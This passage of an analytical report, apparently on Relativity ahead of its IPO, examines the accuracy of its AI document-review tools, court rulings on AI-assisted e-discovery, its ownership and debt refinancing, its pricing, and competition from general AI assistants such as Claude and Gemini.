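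Relativity also publishes results from customers. It reports that the consultancy Kroll used aiR for Review on about 80,000 emails and achieved 94.4 percent recall. The software left about 3,500 documents for people to review, and Kroll expected about 1,000 of them to be relevant. That implies a precision of about 29 percent, almost the same as in Redgrave's test.

Kroll checked the results on a sample designed for 99 percent confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points. A random sample with those settings needs about 660 documents. Only about nine of them would be relevant, because relevant documents are so rare in this collection, and nine is far too few to estimate recall within five points. Kroll may have used a larger or more targeted sample, but Relativity does not say how many relevant documents it contained. The company also claims that the work saved "tens of thousands"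 of hours, which is hard to believe because people reading 50 documents an hour could have read all 80,000 in 1,600 hours.

### Where the software fails and how lawyers check it

Vague instructions are the most obvious source of error. Relativity advises against pasting in the other side's requests for documents, which are often long and legalistic, and recommends summarising what makes a document relevant in five to ten clear sentences. In a live matter Relativity describes, a team sorted 46 requests into ten sets of instructions and scored every document against each set. The team could then see which instructions matched no documents and which were too broad, and choose a different cutoff for each topic.

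The standard analysis reads only extracted text, so Relativity recommends against using it on images, videos or spreadsheets with many formulas. A photograph of a signed contract, for example, might contain crucial evidence but no extracted text. In June 2026 Relativity added custom analyses, in which customers write their own questions for the model, and these can include image analysis, according to the announcement that ACEDS republished. If a document's text is too long, too short or missing, aiR for Review gives it a score of -1, and running it again will not help. Lawyers need to find and read these documents themselves.

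The model may also give the same document a different score on a second run. Relativity says that most changes are small, such as from 1 to 2, and that large ones are rare. But if the lawyers set the cutoff at 2, a change from 1 to 2 determines whether they see the document.

Language models sometimes invent quotations, so the software checks whether each quoted passage appears in the document and treats the result as an error if it doesn't. Relativity says real cases of invention are extremely rare and formatting in forms and spreadsheets causes many of the warnings. The check can confirm that a passage is in the document, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the model has understood it.

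Privileged documents need more care, because handing one over can reveal a client's legal advice to the other side. The decision often depends on facts outside the document. An email to "Sam" asking for advice may be privileged if Sam is the company's lawyer but not if Sam is an accountant. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises lawyers to classify the people and organisations involved, check the results and keep human review, since the supervising lawyer remains responsible for decisions. It also advises them to find out whether a vendor keeps client data or trains models on it. Relativity says it does not let anyone use customers' data to train third-party models.

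Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for checking how well the AI sorts documents. Cormack and Grossman collected earlier studies that measured overlap the same way theirs did. Overlap was between 0.16 and 0.35 for different professional reviewers, and between 0.60 and 0.81 when a single expert judged the same documents twice. When a model and a reviewer disagree, either may therefore be wrong.

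Redgrave's test included an attempt to tell these apart. The expert took a second look at 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR for Review had marked relevant, this time with the model's reasons in front of him. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron calculates in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had originally missed at least 12 percent of the relevant documents. But he points out that no second expert checked whether the first was right to change his decisions or had been wrongly swayed by the model's reasons. The expert did not reconsider any documents that he had marked relevant, so the exercise could not show whether the model's reasons would also have led him to reverse correct decisions.

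### What courts have accepted

US courts began accepting TAR in 2012, when a federal judge in New York approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Three years later, another decision from the same district called it "black letter law", or settled law, that courts would permit a party to use TAR on its own documents. Courts do not require a fixed level of recall. According to Omrani and colleagues, US civil courts generally consider 70 to 85 percent reasonable, so the 84 percent in the worked example would usually be enough.

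Courts have become more demanding about how lawyers measure recall. In April 2025 the magistrate judge in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* rejected a defendant's plan to sample only the unread documents and required samples from the whole collection, including documents that reviewers had already accepted or rejected. A court had ordered similar checks in lawsuits against Uber over sexual assaults on passengers.

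In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted that courts had not yet decided whether lawyers could rely on generative AI for final decisions about relevance. The issue came up in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a northern California case in which LinkedIn told the plaintiffs it was using aiR for Review to make those decisions. People checked samples of the results. On 30 June, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three of the plaintiffs' demands about the process, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*.

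The plaintiffs had objected that LinkedIn first used 25 search terms to reduce the collection. Beeler found this filtering reasonable because running several terabytes of documents through aiR for Review would be expensive. The plaintiffs also wanted elusion estimates and other measurements, but Beeler refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's work. According to DLA Piper (2026), their only complaint was that the collection for review contained 204,444 documents. However, Beeler ordered both sides to discuss whether the search terms were adequate.

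That discussion could matter more to the plaintiffs than the AI's accuracy. If the search terms captured 70 percent of the relevant documents and aiR for Review then found 88 percent of those, LinkedIn would find about 62 percent overall. A validation sample taken from the search results would not reveal the documents the search terms missed.

The ruling helps Relativity because Beeler applied the existing disclosure rules for TAR and added none for generative AI, as Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains. HaystackID's *“Search, Forward” with AI* compares the ruling's importance with that of *Da Silva Moore*, but notes that Beeler did not say AI review was better than the alternatives. The order does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs had not challenged LinkedIn's right to let AI make the decisions, so Beeler did not have to rule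 on it. She also had no recall figure, so her order is not evidence that the software was accurate.

It remains unclear whether a company must show its opponent the instructions it gave the model, or the model's written reasons. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) advises lawyers to treat the instructions as confidential legal work. The paper also cites *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, which went the other way from *Schulte* on disclosure two days later. In that case, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant while training a TAR system.

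Parties can settle some of these questions in advance. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, another northern California case, the two sides agreed on a protocol for electronic evidence that covers generative AI, and the magistrate judge adopted it, according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. The protocol requires documented procedures, records of what the AI did and human confirmation of privilege decisions, according to *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, from the podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger. Agreements like this could make AI review less risky for Relativity's customers, but they would also add work.

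### Relativity's other AI products

aiR for Privilege predicts which documents the law may protect from disclosure and drafts the descriptions for the list of withheld documents. It has been on sale since 2024, and in October 2025 Relativity (2025) announced that it would include it and aiR for Review in RelativityOne's standard price. Customers said that aiR for Privilege had cut review time by up to 80 percent and found thousands of privileged documents that they would otherwise have missed. Relativity did not publish recall or precision figures with these claims.

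aiR for Case Strategy extracts facts from documents, builds timelines and summarises witness testimony. Relativity says it can also suggest interview questions based on the documents. The company released it to a limited group of customers in March 2025 and launched it fully in early 2026.

aiR Assist answers plain-language questions about a collection and cites the documents it used. It became generally available in June 2026, and Relativity planned to make it a standard feature by the end of that month, according to TechIntelPro's *Relativity Expands aiR for Review With Assist and Custom Analyses* (2026).

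The accuracy studies of aiR for Review provide little evidence of how well these last two products work. A reviewer can mark a relevance decision right or wrong, but a question such as "Why did the manufacturer cancel the contract?" may have several good answers. Relativity itself says that recall and precision do not suit aiR Assist, because there is no single correct answer to compare its written answers with. An answer could cite real documents and still leave out the most important one.

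The same difficulty applies to claiR, a conversational assistant that Relativity designed for lawyers who don't normally use its e-discovery tools. Relativity announced on 12 August that claiR would answer questions using the full record of a matter, including millions of documents and the connections between them, without moving the data out of the platform (Relativity, 2026). A&O Shearman, Foley & Lardner and K&L Gates were the first law firms to get early access. Relativity added Skadden in September and repeated its plan for a general release in early 2027 (Relativity, 2026).

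## Who owns Relativity, and what is known of its finances?

Relativity's largest known shareholder is the private equity firm Silver Lake, which agreed to buy a minority stake in 2021. The founder, Andrew Sieja, and the investment firm Iconiq also held shares at that time. Relativity has not published its revenue, its profit or the size of any shareholder's stake. More is known about its debt because some of its former lenders have to list their loans in public filings.

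### The founder, Iconiq and Silver Lake

Relativity took little outside money in its first 20 years. Iconiq, which manages money for wealthy families and institutions, invested $125 million in 2015, when Relativity was still called kCura. The company raised no more outside money until Silver Lake invested, according to the local technology site Built In Chicago.

Relativity (2021) announced the deal with Silver Lake on 18 March 2021 without giving an amount or a valuation. Silver Lake would take seats on the board, and Iconiq would "remain a key investor". Ambrogi (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Silver Lake would become the largest shareholder with "a significant minority stake", which would mean that no shareholder held a majority. Relativity has not said whether Silver Lake has a contractual right to block decisions such as a sale of the company, which could give it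 more power than its stake suggests.

It is also unclear who received Silver Lake's money. Relativity said the investment would support its expansion abroad and its work on Trace, a product that searches employees' messages for signs of misconduct such as insider trading. That suggests at least some of the money went to the company. But Silver Lake may also have bought shares from Sieja, Iconiq or employees, and that money would have gone to them.

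Silver Lake's *Relativity*, a page on the firm's website with a 2025 copyright date, lists the company as a current investment of "Silver Lake Partners & Alpine". Silver Lake Partners takes large stakes in technology companies. Alpine typically makes investments with more protection against losses, such as loans or preferred shares, whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders. Some of Silver Lake's investment in Relativity may therefore take one of these forms. Preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares at an IPO, and the conversion terms would affect the size of other shareholders' stakes.

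Silver Lake had been an investor in Relativity for five years when the company filed. Private equity funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, and a listing would let Silver Lake sell its stake gradually. This is a plausible motive for the IPO, though neither company has cited it. Existing owners usually agree not to sell any more shares for about 180 days after an IPO, so Silver Lake would probably remain a large shareholder for some time.

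Relativity borrows through Relativity ODA LLC, a limited liability company. An LLC has members instead of stockholders, so Relativity would normally need a corporation to issue the Class A common stock it plans to sell. It could convert the LLC into a corporation or put a corporation above it, and it may already have done so. Keeping the LLC below a listed corporation would be consistent with the tax arrangement in which earlier owners hold their economic stake in a partnership, but also with simpler structures.

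### What the 2021 valuation included

The valuation of about $3.6 billion, "including debt", comes from people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal's report on the deal, *Silver Lake to Invest in Legal-and-Compliance Software Firm Relativity* (Gottfried, 2021). The figure includes what Relativity owed to lenders as well as the value of its shares. If it had owed $400 million and had no cash, for example, its shares would have been worth $3.2 billion. Relativity has not said how much it owed at the time.

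Later reports often gave the $3.6 billion valuation without saying that it included debt. Srivastava and Global Legal Post, for example, both took the figure from PitchBook, a database of private investments. PitchBook may have taken it from the Journal, so these reports do little to confirm it. Other accounts put the valuation at $3.5 billion. The difference is less than 3 percent and could come from rounding, so it does not point to a separate deal. The $3.6 billion figure is the better one to use because it has a clear origin and date.

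Srivastava also reported that Relativity had "raised roughly $2.35 billion to date", without separating shares from loans. The total almost certainly includes debt, because the known share deals are too small to explain it. Silver Lake took a minority stake in a business worth about $3.6 billion including debt, so it should have paid less than $1.8 billion. Iconiq's $125 million brings the maximum to about $1.93 billion, more than $400 million short of the total, and there are no reports of another large share sale.

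The $2.35 billion total for money "raised" may include all of the $920 million refinancing that Relativity completed in January 2026. Subtracting that and Iconiq's investment leaves about $1.3 billion for Silver Lake's stake and any earlier loans. A refinancing mostly replaces old debt, so including it can count the same borrowing twice. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much investors have paid for shares.

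### How Relativity charges

Relativity charges cloud customers mainly for the amount of data they keep on its platform, usually under a subscription. It does not publish a general price list. At a hypothetical rate of $10 per gigabyte per month, the manufacturer in the contract dispute would pay $54,000 to keep 300 gigabytes on the platform for 18 months, even if the lawyers finished reviewing the documents in the first few weeks. Relativity therefore benefits from slow lawsuits, although customers can reduce their bills by moving inactive matters to cheaper storage.

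A subscription typically commits the customer to minimum spending, which makes Relativity's revenue steadier than the flow of lawsuits. A single settlement can remove several terabytes of data from the platform, but a law firm with hundreds of matters will probably have data from other matters to replace it.

Service providers buy access to the platform and resell it to their clients along with their own work. If a provider pays Relativity $6 per gigabyte and charges its client $10, Relativity's revenue is $6. Relativity avoids much of the cost of finding and supporting that client, but the provider deals with the client directly and could steer it to a rival platform.

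Consilio renewed its contract with Relativity in 2026. Another provider, Parcels, added three of the aiR products to its services that September, according to Relativity's newsroom. Relativity also ranks its providers, and in August it gave TCDI "Gold" status and Purpose Legal "Silver". It has not said how much of its revenue comes through providers. In its public S-1, Relativity would have to disclose any customer that accounts for 10 percent or more of revenue, which would show whether it depends heavily on a large provider such as Consilio.

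Any estimate of revenue from the 93 petabytes of data that Relativity reported for April 2026 depends almost entirely on the assumed price. At an average of $1 per gigabyte per month, revenue would be about $1.1 billion a year. At 25 cents, it would be about $280 million. The 93 petabytes may also include data that brings in little or no revenue, such as archived matters.

### AI review in the standard price

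Relativity originally charged extra for aiR for Review and aiR for Privilege, but announced in October 2025 that its standard price would cover both. In the year between their launch and that announcement, more than 200 customers used them on over 25 million documents. That is far fewer than the 14 billion documents that customers loaded in roughly the first eight months of 2017.

Relativity therefore probably gave up little revenue at first. Purpose Legal's use of aiR for Review on 300,000 documents allows a rough estimate. The company reported avoiding more than 4,000 hours of work and saving more than $70,000. If its reviewers cost $40 an hour, the avoided work was worth about $160,000, so the software and any other expenses would have cost about $90,000, or 30 cents a document. At that rate, 25 million documents would have brought in $7.5 million, but Relativity's revenue from them was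 probably lower because the $90,000 may include other expenses.

Including the AI in the standard price could cost Relativity more as customers use it more, because Relativity pays for the OpenAI models behind its products. If the models cost one cent per document, 25 million documents would cost $250,000 and a billion would cost $10 million. When customers paid extra for the AI, heavier use could bring in revenue to cover that cost. Under the standard price, a customer who tests five sets of instructions on a million documents could add $50,000 to Relativity's costs without paying more. Relativity could limit use, switch to cheaper models or raise the standard price when contracts come up for renewal. Its announcement mentioned none of these.

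Faster review could also reduce the main source of revenue. If AI helped the manufacturer settle its dispute after 12 months instead of 18, its hypothetical storage bill would fall from $54,000 to $36,000. But including the AI gives customers with their own servers a reason to move to the cloud and existing cloud customers a reason to stay. Keeping one large law firm could easily bring in more than the fees lost from many small reviews.

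The S-1 would help investors judge the result by showing Relativity's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing. It might also show how much existing customers' spending changes from year to year. However, bundling makes it harder to tell how much customers are willing to pay for the AI. aiR for Case Strategy could show this more clearly, because the October announcement did not include it in the standard price. More than 40 customers used it on over a million documents between March and October 2025.

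Relativity also announced Rel Labs, an investment arm that buys stakes in other legal technology companies. In August 2026 it joined a $13.5 million funding round for Newcode, which makes AI software for law firms. The size of its investment is not listed in Relativity's newsroom, but even the full round is small compared with the company's debt.

### The January 2026 refinancing

The $920 million refinancing consists of a $720 million loan and a $200 million revolving credit facility, according to Global Legal Post, which cites S&P Global. Relativity can borrow from the facility, repay it and borrow again, so $920 million is the most it could borrow under the deal at any one time. If it has not used the facility, it owes $720 million or slightly less, depending on how much of the loan it has repaid.

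Relativity's previous loan came from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying loans that banks have arranged. The lenders included funds run by Blackstone, Apollo, Blue Owl and Ares, according to Private Equity Wire's *JPMorgan-led refinancing cuts Relativity’s private debt costs*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The new loan is a term loan, a fixed sum that Relativity must repay within seven years. A group of banks led by JPMorgan Chase sold it to investors. If Relativity can't pay, the new lenders have first claim on the assets it pledged.

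The new loan's interest rate is 2.75 percentage points above a benchmark that moves with market rates. Bloomberg calculated that Relativity would save at least $12.3 million a year. If the entire saving comes from a lower margin over the benchmark on $720 million, the old margin was about 1.7 points higher, or roughly 4.5 points.

The former lenders' records support this estimate. BDC·info's *Blue Owl Technology Income Corp*, which reproduces a lending fund's list of holdings, shows a loan to Relativity ODA at 4.50 points above the benchmark, apparently at the end of 2025. BDC·info's *Blue Owl Capital Corp II* shows the same margin for another Blue Owl fund. A cut of 1.75 points would save $12.6 million a year on $720 million. Bloomberg's slightly lower figure would fit an old loan of about $703 million, which would also be consistent with Private Equity Wire's statement that only part of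 the new loan repaid the old one.

The table below compares the two loans. The interest figures assume a benchmark rate of 3.7 percent and a balance of $720 million for both.

| | Old private loan | New term loan |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above benchmark | 4.50 points | 2.75 points |
| Final repayment | May 2029 | About January 2033 |
| Yearly interest | $59.0 million | $46.4 million |

If the benchmark rate rises by one percentage point, the new loan will cost Relativity another $7.2 million a year, unless the company has bought protection against higher rates. Investors paid 99.75 cents on the dollar for the loan, so Relativity would have received about $718.2 million before fees but must repay $720 million. The banks first offered the loan at 99.5 cents, and demand was strong enough for them to raise the price.

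The Blue Owl funds seem to have had few doubts about Relativity's ability to repay. They valued their parts of the old loan at $45.11 million and $19.16 million, both slightly more than they had paid. The loan's margin was also close to the first fund's average of 4.68 points, so Relativity looked like a fairly ordinary borrower. These valuations are weaker evidence than market prices because private loans rarely trade, so the funds have to estimate their value.

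Relativity's timing was good, since it would probably have paid more to borrow a few months later. Octus' *Planview Unable to Secure Private Credit for Refinancing* describes how another software company, Planview, failed to replace a $1.3 billion loan due in 2027. The price of that loan fell from 99 cents on the dollar at the start of January 2026 to 77 cents, as investors sold software companies' debt and shares over fears about AI. Relativity might not have had the same trouble, because Planview already had a low credit rating, which Moody's cut further in March.

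The new loan, due in about 2033, also makes it easier for Relativity to wait for share prices to improve before going public. The company was already under no immediate pressure to find cash, because its old loan was not due until 2029.

Neither the press reports on the refinancing nor the Blue Owl funds' lists give Relativity's revenue or earnings, so it is impossible to say whether $720 million is a heavy debt for the company. If Relativity earned $180 million a year before interest, tax and similar charges, the debt would be four times its earnings, which many software companies could manage. At $90 million a year, it would be eight times earnings and leave much less room for a bad year.

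### The reported $750 million offering

On the day Relativity announced its filing, Hoodline's *Relativity Files Confidentially For IPO, Eyes $750M Raise* (2026) reported that the IPO could raise about $750 million and value the company at about $4 billion. Hoodline, a local news site that uses AI to help write its articles, credited Chicago Business Journal, which had taken the figures from Bloomberg. Both figures therefore come from a single Bloomberg report, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Relativity has not confirmed either figure, and both could have changed since March.

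If $4 billion is the value of all the shares after the sale, investors would be buying about 19 percent of the company. Relativity would be worth about 11 percent more than its 2021 valuation of $3.6 billion, an increase of about 2 percent a year. US consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over those five years, so Relativity's inflation-adjusted value would have fallen.

However, this comparison may be misleading because the 2021 figure included debt and the 2026 figure may not. It also matters who sells the shares. Suppose Relativity has 130 million shares and issues 30 million new ones at $25 each. The company receives $750 million, and its 160 million shares are worth $4 billion. An owner who had 40 percent before the IPO keeps the same number of shares but ends up with 32.5 percent of a company with more cash. After paying the banks' fees, Relativity could use the money to repay nearly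 all of its term loan.

Now suppose Relativity already has 160 million shares, and Silver Lake and other owners sell 30 million of them at $25. The shares are again worth $4 billion in total, and the new investors again own about 19 percent. But the sellers receive the $750 million, and Relativity still owes $720 million. The whole business is worth more in this case, because its value must cover both the shares and the debt.

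The table shows how much difference these assumptions make if Relativity owes $720 million, has no other debt or cash, pays no fees, and uses any new money to repay the loan.

| What the $4 billion covers | Who sells the shares | Value of the business including debt | Change since 2021 | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | Relativity | $3.97 billion | +10% | 19% |
| Shares only | Existing owners | $4.72 billion | +31% | 19% |
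| Shares and debt | Relativity | $4.00 billion | +11% | 19% |
| Shares and debt | Existing owners | $4.00 billion | +11% | 23% |

Even the 31 percent increase would amount to less than 6 percent a year since 2021. Silver Lake's return could be higher or lower, depending on how much debt Relativity had at the time of the investment and whether Silver Lake received preferred shares.

Many IPOs include both new shares and shares sold by existing owners. The S-1 would have to give the split, name the main sellers and explain how the company planned to use its part of the money. If Relativity sold most of the shares and repaid its loan, it could save more than $40 million a year in interest at the assumed benchmark rate. If Silver Lake sold most of them, some investors might worry that it expected slower growth, although a private equity firm may also sell because its fund is getting old.

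## Do general AI models threaten Relativity's business?

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 free plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. One of them helped lawyers review contracts, sort non-disclosure agreements and track compliance. On 3 February, investors sold shares in legal and data companies. Thomson Reuters fell about 15 percent, LexisNexis's owner RELX 14 percent, Wolters Kluwer 13 percent and LegalZoom nearly 20 percent, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. ComplexDiscovery's *Market Reaction or Overreaction* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters was down by as much as 18 percent during the day.

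The selling spread well beyond legal software. DIGIT reported that shares fell 13 percent at the London Stock Exchange Group, 10 percent at the accounting software company Sage and 7 percent at the credit reporting company Experian. Investors were probably reacting to what Anthropic might release next, since a tool for reviewing contracts posed no direct threat to any of these companies.

The reasoning behind the share sales applies to Relativity, although the plug-in did not review evidence either and none of these companies is mainly an e-discovery business. For Thomson Reuters, the threat was less to its database of legal materials than to its software for automating lawyers' tasks, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Relativity also sells software for lawyers' tasks, and it has no comparable database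 because the documents on its platform belong to its customers. It announced its IPO filing about six weeks after the share sales.

Anthropic soon presented itself as a partner to the industry. On 24 February it announced that Claude would connect to software from LegalZoom, Intapp and Harvey, a start-up that makes an AI assistant for lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) noted that no similar sell-off followed.

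### Claude for Legal and Gemini Enterprise for Legal

Anthropic launched a much larger product, Claude for Legal, on 12 May. It includes 12 plug-ins for different kinds of legal work and more than 20 connectors to other companies' software, according to Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an AI assistant use another program's data and functions.

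The litigation plug-in manages legal holds, builds timelines, helps lawyers prepare to question witnesses and works on lists of privileged documents. Relativity sells tools for several of the same jobs. Anthropic did not list reviewing a whole collection of evidence among the plug-in's tasks. Even so, Fortune (2026) concluded that Anthropic had become a direct participant in legal work as well as a supplier of models to companies such as Harvey.

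Google followed on 25 August with a preview of Gemini Enterprise for Legal and named four law firms as launch customers: Cleary Gottlieb, Freshfields, Weil and Williams & Connolly (Google Cloud, 2026). The product drafts briefs, checks citations, reviews contracts and suggests passages to black out in court filings. ComplexDiscovery's *Google's legal AI launch is narrower than its connector roster suggests* points out that none of the four firms described a matter it had run through the product, and that Google did not announce its own e-discovery review application.

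Both products also help companies answer individuals' requests for their personal data, which Relativity counts as "non-litigation" work. A request that involves a few hundred emails doesn't need a platform designed for millions of documents, and a company that already pays for Gemini or Claude could use that instead. General models may therefore limit Relativity's expansion into smaller jobs before they reduce its work on large lawsuits.

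### The case for replacement

aiR for Review reads documents with models that Relativity rents from OpenAI, and Relativity's customers could rent them too. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 found most of the relevant documents with little more than the human reviewers' instructions, and Cormack and Grossman's much simpler classifier roughly matched aiR for Review. Relativity is therefore not the only company that can offer accurate document sorting.

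It has also become very cheap. The table applies OpenAI's launch prices to half a million documents, assuming that each document and the instructions total 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies use for billing) and that the model replies with 300. The first row assumes a reviewer who costs $40 an hour and reads 50 documents an hour.

| Who or what reads the documents | Cost per document | Cost of 500,000 documents |
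|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewer | 80 cents | $400,000 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.8 cents | $39,000 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 0.11 cents | $550 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.77 cents | $3,850 |

OpenAI also bills for the text that its newer models generate while reasoning, which could multiply the last two figures several times, though they would still be small. By 2023 the model already cost about a tenth as much as the reviewer, so later price cuts have added little to the savings from replacing people. They matter more for how much a software company can charge on top of the model's cost. Purpose Legal's results suggested that it paid up to 30 cents a document for aiR for Review, a price that gave a customer with a few programmers good reason to buy directly from OpenAI.

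Relativity removed most of that reason when it included aiR for Review in its standard price. A cloud customer that now sends its documents to an outside model pays for that model without reducing its Relativity bill. The change protects the platform, but it also suggests that Relativity doubted it could keep charging separately for this kind of AI.

Storage fees are harder to protect. A company could run a cheap model over its employees' mailboxes and load only the promising documents into Relativity. If the manufacturer in the contract dispute first filtered its 300 gigabytes down to 100, its hypothetical storage bill would fall from $54,000 to $18,000. Microsoft and Google are well placed to offer this filtering because they already host many companies' email. Microsoft sells e-discovery tools called Purview that can preserve and search mailboxes where they are.

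Lawyers already filter data before loading it, usually with search terms, and the court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* accepted that. It is unclear whether AI filtering has started to reduce how much data Relativity stores. The company's published totals can't show this, because it appears to have changed what it counts.

Lawyers could also end up doing most of their work in an assistant. A litigator might ask Claude what the sales director knew about the cancellation, check the emails it cites and draft a letter without opening Relativity. Relativity would still collect its storage fees, but lawyers who never see the platform would have little reason to care which platform their firm pays for. The firm could then put its next matter on a cheaper one without retraining them.

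### Why a large lawsuit still needs a platform

Half a million documents of 1,300 tokens each come to 650 million tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens at once could take in only about 770 documents, so another program has to feed them to it, record each decision and try again when something fails. A programmer could write a basic version quickly, but it takes much longer to build software that opens hundreds of file types, keeps attachments with their emails, hides privileged passages and numbers every page that goes to the other side. A mistake here could reveal a client's legal advice to its opponent.

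Controlling who can see the evidence is another difficulty. The manufacturer's outside lawyers, its in-house team and an expert witness may each be allowed to see different documents. Law firms also maintain ethical walls, which keep lawyers for one client away from another client's files. Google acknowledged in its launch release that general-purpose tools lack controls like these.

Google partly solves the problem with connectors that apply the permissions a firm has already set in other companies' software. Google Cloud's *Purpose-built to streamline legal work* states that Gemini operates across those systems "rather than replacing them". Google could later drop that sales promise, but for now its product depends on platforms such as Relativity's. Activant Capital, an investment firm, makes the same argument about Claude's plug-ins, which it says are designed on the assumption that specialist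 software is already in place.

ComplexDiscovery notes that when one assistant is linked to many systems, no single platform's log covers everything the assistant did. A legal team that may have to explain its review to a judge is better off if the documents, the decisions and the log are in one place.

Defensible sampling gives Relativity less protection. A team can draw and code a random sample with any software, and the rules the judge applied in *Schulte* do not favour a particular vendor. A law firm that built its own tool and tested it properly could reasonably expect the same treatment.

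Customers' existing data protects Relativity's revenue, but only for the few years that a case lasts. Everlaw says that 93 of the Am Law 200 use its platform, and Relativity has claimed 198. If both counts are right, at least 91 of these firms use both. Moving a lawsuit to another platform halfway through is risky because the reviewers' tags and test results have to move too, but a firm with two platforms can choose between them for each new matter. Firms that still run Relativity on their own servers will face this choice by the January 2028 cloud deadline.

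### What customers have done so far

The service provider Consilio renewed its Relativity contract in September 2026, after Claude for Legal and Google's preview had come out. The renewal is fairly good evidence that a large, expert customer does not expect to do without the platform soon, but it does not show whether Consilio negotiated a lower price.

Consilio also has its own connector to Claude, which gives clients access to their live matters and to Aurora, Consilio's AI product. A provider can therefore keep paying Relativity to hold documents while steering clients towards AI other than Relativity's. Relativity would then keep its storage revenue but find it harder to justify higher prices with its own AI.

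Law firms are also building tools. Freshfields (2026) has developed software that gives all its lawyers access to Claude, and is working with Anthropic on agents that carry out multi-step legal tasks. Law Gazette argued that the deal could let Anthropic and Freshfields compete directly with specialist legal AI products. However, the firm's main areas of focus are research, contract review, drafting, due diligence and business services, not e-discovery. Freshfields is also testing Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, CoCounsel, and has a multi-year partnership with Google, so it has not committed to one supplier.

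Freshfields also appears to be advising on Anthropic's offering. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) list three of the firm's lawyers among the recipients of copies, which normally indicates that role. Freshfields is therefore not a disinterested customer, though its praise for Claude may be sincere.

Anthropic also quotes Christopher Kercher, a law firm partner with almost no coding experience who built a litigation platform on Claude for a real trial. This shows how easy it has become to make custom software. But Kercher describes giving Claude a chronology, key excerpts and the themes of the case. Someone first had to find those excerpts in the evidence, which is the part of the work that Relativity sells.

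None of these examples involves a large firm replacing Relativity with a general model. They are also early, since Claude for Legal was less than seven months old in early December and a firm would be unlikely to move an active lawsuit to try it.

### What Relativity lets outside assistants do

Relativity has connected its platform to Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot. The Gemini connection is for administrators, including litigation support staff, service providers and developers. They can type requests in plain language to open a matter, arrange a workspace, change who has access or see how people are using the platform. A support manager could ask Gemini to set up a workspace for the distributor's lawsuit and give six lawyers access to it, but could not use it to find out what the sales director wrote.

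Relativity set this boundary deliberately. In Relativity (2026), company president Chris Brown said that sensitive data would never leave the platform and that "the substantive analysis" would stay within Relativity aiR. Everlaw made the opposite choice, as the table shows.

| Assistant | What Relativity's connection permits | What Everlaw's connection permits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Set up matters, arrange workspaces, manage access, analyse usage | Search, organise and retrieve documents |
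| Gemini | Set up matters, arrange workspaces, manage access and workflows, monitor usage | Search and retrieve documents (in a limited preview at launch) |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Set up workspaces, organise case data, manage legal operations | Search the documents, explore the case, follow the team's progress |

Relativity and Everlaw both announced ChatGPT connections on 17 September. Relativity (2026) presented its connection as part of a deeper relationship with OpenAI. *Everlaw Brings Frontier AI Closer to the Evidence with ChatGPT Plugin* (Sullivan, 2026) described Everlaw as a controlled "evidence layer" for ChatGPT.

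Relativity's approach has a security advantage, because evidence that never reaches an outside assistant can't leak from it. The approach also gives lawyers a reason to keep using Relativity's own AI. But a lawyer who wants to use Claude or ChatGPT to ask questions about the evidence can do so with Everlaw and not with Relativity. Holland & Knight, a large US law firm, has praised Everlaw's connection to Claude for bringing the right evidence into the firm's work.

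Activant Capital describes a similar split between two legal publishers. Thomson Reuters lets Claude draw on its legal database, while LexisNexis runs Claude's skills inside its own product. Relativity is closer to LexisNexis. It could adopt Thomson Reuters' approach fairly easily, since it already has working connections and would only need to give them access to the documents. Pricing would be the harder problem if lawyers then stopped using Relativity's own assistant.

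Relativity does not plan to make its assistant, claiR, generally available until early 2027. By then, lawyers will have had well over half a year to get used to searching documents in Everlaw from Claude.

Relativity is also expanding into Microsoft Word, where lawyers write most of their documents. On 12 June it announced that it had bought Gavel, whose software drafts and reviews documents in Word. LawFuel's *Relativity's Legal AI Play Takes Aim at Microsoft Word* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Relativity plans to let lawyers open a document from a matter in Word, edit it and have every change saved back to the platform. A lawyer could then move from an email about the cancellation to a finished court filing without leaving Relativity's products. But Relativity will face strong competition, because Claude also works inside Word and Microsoft controls the program.

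Relativity's investment arm, Rel Labs, holds small stakes in start-ups that take other approaches. If one of them, such as Newcode, becomes popular with lawyers, Relativity would profit and might get an early partnership. The investments are probably too small to make up for losing much of the main business.

### How the rivals' AI compares

Everlaw's AI is the closest match to Relativity's. Its Deep Dive feature answers questions about a collection of documents, and Coding Suggestions recommends how to tag each one. On 25 August Everlaw announced links with Google, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Harvey and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. It is therefore betting that lawyers will use many AI assistants and need one secure place for the evidence.

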